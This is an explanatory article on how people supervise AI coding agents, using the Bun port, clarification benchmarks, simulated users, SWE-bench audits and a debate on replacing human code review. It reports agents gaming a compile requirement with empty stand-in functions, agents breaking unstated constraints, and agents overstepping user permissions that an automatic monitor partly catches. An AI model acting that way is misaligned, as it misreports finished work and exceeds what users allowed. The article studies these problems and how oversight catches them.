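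Sumner still spent most of the 11 days monitoring the work. He read the agents' output and, when something went wrong, changed the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. Early on, the agents interfered with one another's unsaved changes. Later, when he asked them to make the code compile, they replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins, a clear example of specification gaming. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the behaviour stopped within hours. Before merging, he read much of the new code beside the old and made sure the tests were really running.

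The port is known to have broken 19 things that had worked before, and the team fixed them all. Most of these failures came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, an agent left in a temporary value that cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Real projects exceeded the new limit, which a million checks hadn't covered. The agents also copied at least one old mistake from the original.

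Anthropic's coding agent, which is built on Bun, has used the new version since June 2026. Sumner reported that barely anyone noticed, which is about the best response users can give to a port. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and supplied an unreleased model for the project. At public prices, using the model would have cost about $165,000.

The project is strong evidence that one person can direct a very large amount of work when a program and its tests already record what people want, but it is much weaker evidence about new products. If the shop moved its existing refund screen to another language, agents could find a clear answer in the old code about whether refunds go to the buyer's card, but that answer would be out of date if the shop was changing its refund policy. Sumner also had the authority and knowledge to settle any question the code left open, so he never had to wait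 for a customer.

### Four ways to ration attention

These cases suggest several ways to use a supervisor's limited time. The table lists four, starting with the one that has the best evidence.

| Method | At the shop | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Review by risk | The manager checks refund limits but not the layout | An experiment, but on dangerous commands only |
| Grant decision rights in advance | Agents may choose the wording but not who gets a refund | Case reports |
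| Batch questions | The agent asks all its refund questions in one conversation | Indirect usage data |
| Limit unfinished work | Nobody starts a new screen while three await the manager | Engineers' experience |

In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, while an automatic check blocked 89 percent. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automatic check. People chose which mode to use, so some of this difference may come from the people or their tasks. When Anthropic tested an earlier version of the check on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, it missed 17 percent.

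These figures all measure whether an action is dangerous, not whether anyone wants the result. Any competent reviewer would see that a command to delete a database is risky, but a wrong refund rule looks like ordinary code. A filter for acceptance would have to predict which results the support manager would reject, and none of these studies tested one. Until someone does, it would be sensible for her to check a few random results as well as the risky ones, as Lopopolo did with merged code, so that she can see what the filter misses.

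Giving agents decision rights saves even more time, because they don't have to ask at all. The OpenAI team let agents merge their own changes but not release the app, and the healthcare operator let them change the private copy of her system but not the live one. Neither case shows how results would have differed if a person had approved each decision. The automated repair on the healthcare platform shows that a machine with permission to act can act on its own mistaken diagnosis. It seems safest to start with rights over actions that are easy to undo.

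Vague permissions also make agents harder to supervise. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the automatic check had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request hasn't given it permission to overwrite the code's shared history, and a support manager who asks for faster refunds hasn't agreed to a higher refund limit. A useful permission would specify what the agent may decide and what it may not, such as allowing it to change any wording on the screen but no amounts.

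Whoever grants an agent a right must also have that right. If a developer writes the rules for twenty agents without asking the support manager, all twenty will repeat any mistake in those rules. The rules also need maintenance. Lopopolo's team first tried one large instruction file, but people stopped updating it and the agents couldn't distinguish current rules from outdated ones.

One argument for batching decisions is that users reject 39 percent of plans but 3 percent of permission requests. A plan puts many decisions in front of a person at once, before the agent has done much work. The higher rejection rate doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully. If a plan contained 16 independent decisions and users objected to each one 3 percent of the time, they would reject 39 percent of plans without paying any more attention. A fair test would give people the same decisions either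 separately or together and count the mistakes they caught.

Batching questions also requires identifying them early. Sumner's three-hour discussion worked because he and the model could examine the whole program beforehand. With a new product, some questions arise only once people have something to try. The support manager may not realise that clerks need to split a refund between two cards until she sees a screen that can't do it.

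Almost the only evidence for limits on unfinished work is OpenAI's observation that engineers struggled with more than three to five sessions. None of these accounts compares teams that set a limit with teams that didn't. Symphony's specification allows a maximum number of agents running at once, but a finished screen still needs the support manager's attention after its agent has stopped. If she can try out three screens a day, a fourth only makes the queue longer, so the limit should include screens waiting for her.

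Starting that fourth screen later lets the agent use her feedback on the first three, an advantage that the queueing model leaves out. If agents build all four overnight, they may make the same mistake four times, and she will have to find it in each one.

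## Experiments with agents that ask and models that stand in for the customer

If the support manager can't give agents more of her time, they may be able to work with less of it. They could ask her fewer, better questions, or a model could answer questions and judge results in her place. Researchers tested both ideas in 2025 and 2026, mostly on tasks with a known right answer. Such tasks make success easy to measure but leave out customers who haven't yet decided what they want.

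### Agents that don't notice what is missing

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public Python projects. Each problem has a written report and tests that check a repair. The researchers had a model shorten every report, mainly by removing details such as code samples and error messages. An agent then tried to repair the code given the full report, the short one, or the short one and a simulated user it could question. The simulated user was another model, which had the full report and answered only from it.

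When the instructions required agents to ask, all six models fixed significantly more problems than with the short reports alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of the success rate it had with full reports, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54 percent.

Without such instructions, the models almost never asked. In a second experiment, each agent received either a full or a short report and could choose whether to ask questions. The instructions ranged from a neutral note that the agent could ask if anything was unclear to a strong warning that asking was critical to success. In the table, a missed gap is a short report that the agent asked nothing about, and a needless question is one about a full report.

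| Model | Missed gaps, neutral note | Needless questions, neutral note | Missed gaps, strong warning | Needless questions, strong warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Of these four, only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both counts when the researchers pressed it to ask. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama 3.1 mostly asked more questions about all reports, including those with nothing missing. The test may be a little harsh because it counted only the first three turns, so an agent that read the code first and asked later would be marked as missing the gap.

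The agents also differed in what they asked. The two Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked about four questions per task, mostly about how the program should behave. Qwen 3 Coder asked about six questions when forced to ask, and learned only slightly more. Deepseek-v2 often asked about code details that a user was unlikely to know. An agent working on the refund screen should read the code for technical details and ask only about the refund policy.

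### Missing goals and missing rules

The short reports lost several kinds of detail at once. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied each kind separately in *AM-Bench*. They adapted 48 tasks, such as setting access permissions and transcribing audio, and wrote seven versions of each, one complete and six with an unclear or missing goal, context or constraint. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it reads), for a total of 20,160 runs.

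When the goal was unclear or missing, the share of runs that completed the task fell by 57 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask. When the context was poor, agents read and wrote much more text but succeeded no more often. Poor constraints had the most worrying effect, because the share of runs that completed the task fell by only 2 points while the share that kept to the constraints fell by 73 points.

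Huang and colleagues graded agents on rules they had sometimes never seen and gave them tools that could break those rules, so the 73 points don't show how often agents break unstated rules in ordinary work. But agents working for a customer who is too busy to explain everything are in much the same position.

The researchers didn't answer the agents' questions. They estimated the effect of answering by replacing the result of every run in which an agent asked a question with that agent's average result on the complete task. This estimate is generous because it assumes that the user supplies everything the agent lacks. Most constraint violations still remained, which implies that agents usually broke rules in runs where they had asked nothing.

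If the manager has ten minutes before the agents start, she should probably spend much of it on rules, such as who may approve a large refund. An agent that hasn't been told about the approval limit can finish a screen that looks fine, whereas it is likely to ask or fail visibly if it hasn't been told what to build.

Some researchers are trying to train agents to set similar priorities. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures how much different kinds of missing information reduce success on software tasks, and uses the results to design training for agents that ask questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) points out that earlier methods for deciding when to ask treat an answer as equally useful at any point in a task. At the shop, though, an answer about the approval limit is much more useful before the agent has built other features on a guess.

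### Counting the minutes

Whether a question is worth asking depends on how much of a person's time it takes and how often the answer lets the agent complete a task it would otherwise fail. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide enough data for a rough calculation. They removed one or two pieces of information from tasks in three benchmarks, then let agents ask a simulated user questions. They counted a task as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

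One of the benchmarks tests how well agents choose and use software tools. On 100 of its incomplete tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 39 without asking questions and 71 when it could ask them. GPT-5.2 went from 42 to 74. Both models completed 32 more tasks when they could ask, but GPT-5.2 asked many more questions. Suppose the support manager had answered all the questions, and each took her five minutes, including the time to stop her other work and return to it.

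| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks recovered | 32 | 32 |
| Questions over 300 attempts | 186 | About 480 |
| Questions per recovered task | 5.8 | 15 |
| Her minutes per recovered task | 29 | 75 |

She could reduce both figures by about two thirds by answering each question once for all three attempts. But someone would have to work out which attempt had succeeded, which the benchmark does automatically. Five minutes is also too little for any question she has to discuss with other people.

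The manager can instead let the agent guess and correct it afterwards. In the queueing model, she needs 20 minutes to judge a result. If she needs another ten to explain what is wrong, a bad result takes 30 minutes of her time, about as long as answering Claude Sonnet 4.5's questions. Answering GPT-5.2's questions would take more than twice as long, so she would save time by letting it guess, provided she noticed its mistakes.

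In another test on the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked fewer questions when it believed that the user was busy. The researchers told it either that the user was waiting to answer its questions or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. It asked the waiting user 266 questions and the executive 124. The waiting user's answers raised its average progress through the tasks by 25.6 percentage points, and the executive's raised it by 16.7. The additional 142 questions therefore added about half as much progress per question as the 124 asked of the executive. A manager could save hours by adding a sentence about how busy she is, though she would get somewhat less finished work.

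An agent does worse when it fails to ask a useful question. On software tasks from the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11 percent of attempts and completed 79 percent of the tasks with or without a user. GPT-5.2 asked in 81 percent of attempts and completed 69 percent of the tasks without a user and 91 percent with one. On the third benchmark, which simulates office work, no model gained more than about 7 points from asking.

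Pu and colleagues also had a model classify the faults in the agents' questions. The most common fault was combining several questions into one, though a busy manager may prefer to receive questions in a batch.

### Simulated users and real ones

In the clarification experiments by Vijayvargiya and by Pu, the simulated user already had the complete description and was always available. A real support manager may take two days to reply, or realise when she reads the question that the shop has no policy on it. The experiments therefore show how much agents gain from information that somebody already has, and supplying that information is probably the easier part of a customer's job.

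Two comparisons with real people suggest that simulated users are also too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a user with requests such as returning a purchase. The simulators gave more information at the start than people did, objected less often when the conversation went wrong, and often rated the agent more favourably.

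In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for τ-bench's retail tasks. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user, so a team that changes its simulator could mistake the difference for an improvement in its agent. Simulated users made the agent look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones, so subtracting a fixed number of points would not correct the results.

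The simulators were also worse substitutes for some people than for others, and worst for speakers of Indian English and of African American Vernacular English. If the shop tested its refund screen only on simulated clerks, it might miss problems that affect one group of its staff much more than the rest.

Simulated users are still useful. A model that plays a confused clerk can find a broken button within minutes, and the comparison of 31 simulators recommends using them for fast, repeatable experiments and checking claims about real users with real people. At the shop, simulated clerks could try every version of the screen, and a few real clerks could try the best two or three. However, picking the top scorer among a hundred versions tested on simulated clerks would select for the simulation's mistakes, as with any imperfect proxy.

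### Passing the tests and getting accepted

Automatic evaluation of code usually relies on tests. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, compared test results in SWE-bench Verified with the judgments of project maintainers, whose approval a change needs in practice. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and approved only 68 percent of those. After adjusting for this, METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

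Some of the rejected changes were untidy or ignored a project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the program or failed to solve the reported problem, even though they had passed tests meant to check the solution. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually respond to comments and try again. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current agents may do better.

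Experienced maintainers approved 68 percent of the changes that their own projects had accepted, so a model judge that disagrees with a maintainer is not always wrong. A fair evaluation should first measure how often two maintainers agree.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models did not consistently solve. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of about 82 problems (59.4 percent), which is 16 percent of the whole set even if the other 362 problems have no flaws.

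In just over a third of the 138 problems, the tests depended on particular details of the code. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the report, so a correct repair with a different name failed. In nearly a fifth, the tests checked for behaviour that the report did not mention. One report described a single error in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that fixed three errors.

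Models can sometimes pass such tests because they have seen the answer in training. The tests for one problem required a setting that the report didn't mention, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes while solving the problem. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce parts of some problems or solutions. This also affects Vijayvargiya and colleagues' experiment, which used the same 500 problems. Agents that had seen the missing details in training had less to gain from asking. The experiment may therefore understate the value of asking about a new product, where a missing detail, such as a refund policy that the shop hasn't written yet, can't be in the training data.

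OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks are broken. The audit also compared automated reviewers with people. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them, and a researcher made the final decision. Five engineers separately reviewed each task. The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken, and the engineers judged 249 broken. The kinds of fault the two groups identified overlapped in 74 percent of cases.

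The engineers and the agents disagreed most about tests that check too little and let incomplete work pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1 percent. Judging a benchmark differs from judging a refund screen, but deciding whether to accept the screen also depends on noticing what is missing. The engineers saw only tasks that the filter had already flagged, so the comparison can't measure how many faults both groups missed.

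### Writing down a maintainer's judgement

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, tries to grade whether a project's maintainer would merge a change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Maintainers of well-known public projects write the tasks and grading criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task. Tests check how the program behaves, while models judge qualities such as readability. A change scores zero if it fails any blocking criterion, meaning one the maintainer would insist on before merging. Other changes earn a weighted score for the criteria they meet.

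The people who wrote the criteria also test them. For each task, they write a deliberately bad solution to see whether it passes and a good but unusual one to see whether it fails. These tests address both kinds of error in SWE-bench Verified.

In one task, agents had to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The output was the same, so a test of the program's behaviour would have passed. The maintainer classed this as a blocking fault because a later change to the function could send the lines to different places.

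Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks and more blocking criteria. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that an agent could infer from the request and the existing code. For example, an agent given a report of a fault in one part of a program should also fix the same fault in a similar part. At the shop, an agent that stops card refunds from paying out twice should check store credit as well.

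On Cognition's benchmark, the best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5 percent, and the next best, GPT-6 Astra, scored 42.8 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 49.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. A change that clears every blocking criterion can still lose points for style, so these scores are not merge rates. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared every blocking criterion in at least 45.5 percent of its attempts, and possibly many more. Cognition sells a coding agent and has an interest in how people measure such agents, though its benchmark leaves every model plenty of room to improve.

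FrontierCode stands in for the maintainers, who don't look at each new solution. Spending forty hours on a task makes sense when many models will attempt it many times. The support manager needs only one refund screen, and at 20 minutes each she could try out 120 screens in that time. Maintainers of public projects also tend to act as both customer and technical reviewer. Much of what they wrote down concerns tests, style and design, and an agent can infer more about those from existing code than about a change in refund policy.

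### Should agents replace human code review?

Monperrus (2026), a software researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argues in *The End of Code Review* that they should for most changes. The paper reports no new experiment but builds a case from earlier research, which runs roughly as follows.

1. Teams review code to find defects, enforce standards, spread knowledge and keep one another aware of changes.
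2. Agents can do all of this at least as well as people, and do it faster and more cheaply.
3. People who review AI-written code give little real assurance, because they approve plausible code without examining it closely.
4. Human review can't keep up with the amount of code that agents write.
5. For most changes, human review therefore costs more than it is worth.

Monperrus concludes that an independent agent should review AI-written code and that people should step in when an agent is uncertain or the risk is high.

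Pull request records support the fourth premise well. The silent approvals in those records and Anthropic's experiment on approval fatigue are some evidence for the third. But poor human review doesn't make agents good reviewers, and the automatic check that outperformed Anthropic's testers looked only for dangerous actions.

The second premise is the weakest. Monperrus cites agents that solve more than 80 percent of SWE-bench problems, but those scores measure how well agents repair code, not how well they review it, and METR's maintainers would have refused about half of the successful repairs. Monperrus also cites studies in which models' review comments were comparable to those of trained people on a significant share of examples. These studies are more relevant, but a model that comments usefully on one change may still miss a serious fault in the next. To spread knowledge, an agent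 can write an explanation of every change, but somebody on the team still has to read it.

Monperrus describes agents' reviews as deterministic, meaning that the same code always gets the same verdict, but current agents are often inconsistent. Pu and colleagues had to create a category for tasks on which repeated attempts by the same agent ended differently. A team could run several reviews and compare them, at some extra cost.

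The fifth premise depends on how many important faults people would catch after agents had finished. Monperrus expects that number to shrink but doesn't measure it. A company could measure it by sending a random sample of agent-approved changes to people who have time to examine them properly. If they found almost no important faults, the case for ending routine technical review would be strong.

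Even then, the argument would have little bearing on acceptance. Monperrus leaves to people any change "whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given access to". That exception could cover much of the work at the shop, since much of what the manager wants is in her head. Monperrus expects developers to spend more time specifying what agents should build. They will then ask the manager more questions or make more decisions on her behalf.

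Human code review may also have helped clarify requirements by accident. Monperrus cites research at Microsoft in which questions about intent were among the most common kinds of review comment. A colleague who asks why clerks can approve their own refunds may lead the team to check with the manager. A team that hands review to agents should make sure that somebody still asks such questions and that the questions reach someone who can answer them.

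### Mistakes that author and judge share

Monperrus acknowledges that a reviewing agent may miss the kinds of fault that a similar agent tends to introduce, and suggests using several agents built on different models. This should help if the models have different weaknesses, but it helps much less if all the agents lack the same information.

Suppose one refund screen in ten contains a serious mistake, and each reviewing agent misses a fifth of the detectable mistakes. The table compares two cases, one in which every mistake is detectable and one in which half of them come from a rule the manager never wrote down.

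| Reviewing agents | Faulty screens approved if every mistake is detectable | Faulty screens approved if half come from the unwritten rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| One | 2% | 6% |
| Three | 0.08% | 5.04% |

The calculation assumes that each agent misses mistakes independently of the others and that a screen fails if any agent finds a mistake. With three agents, nearly all the remaining mistakes in the last column come from the unwritten rule. A fourth agent would make almost no difference, but one conversation with the manager could remove most of those mistakes.

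Tests have the same weakness if an agent writes them from its own understanding of the task. FrontierCode runs an agent's tests on the old code and requires them to fail, which shows that they can detect the change. If the agent wrongly believes that clerks may approve refunds of any size, its tests will fail on the old screen and pass on the new one, even though the rule is wrong.

A reviewer can catch such a mistake only if it has information that the author lacked. That is a reason to give a reviewing agent different information as well as a different model. For example, the agent could read the manager's recent decisions or clerks' complaints about the previous screen. Even a reviewer using the same model as the author might then catch the missing approval limit, provided somebody has written the limit down.
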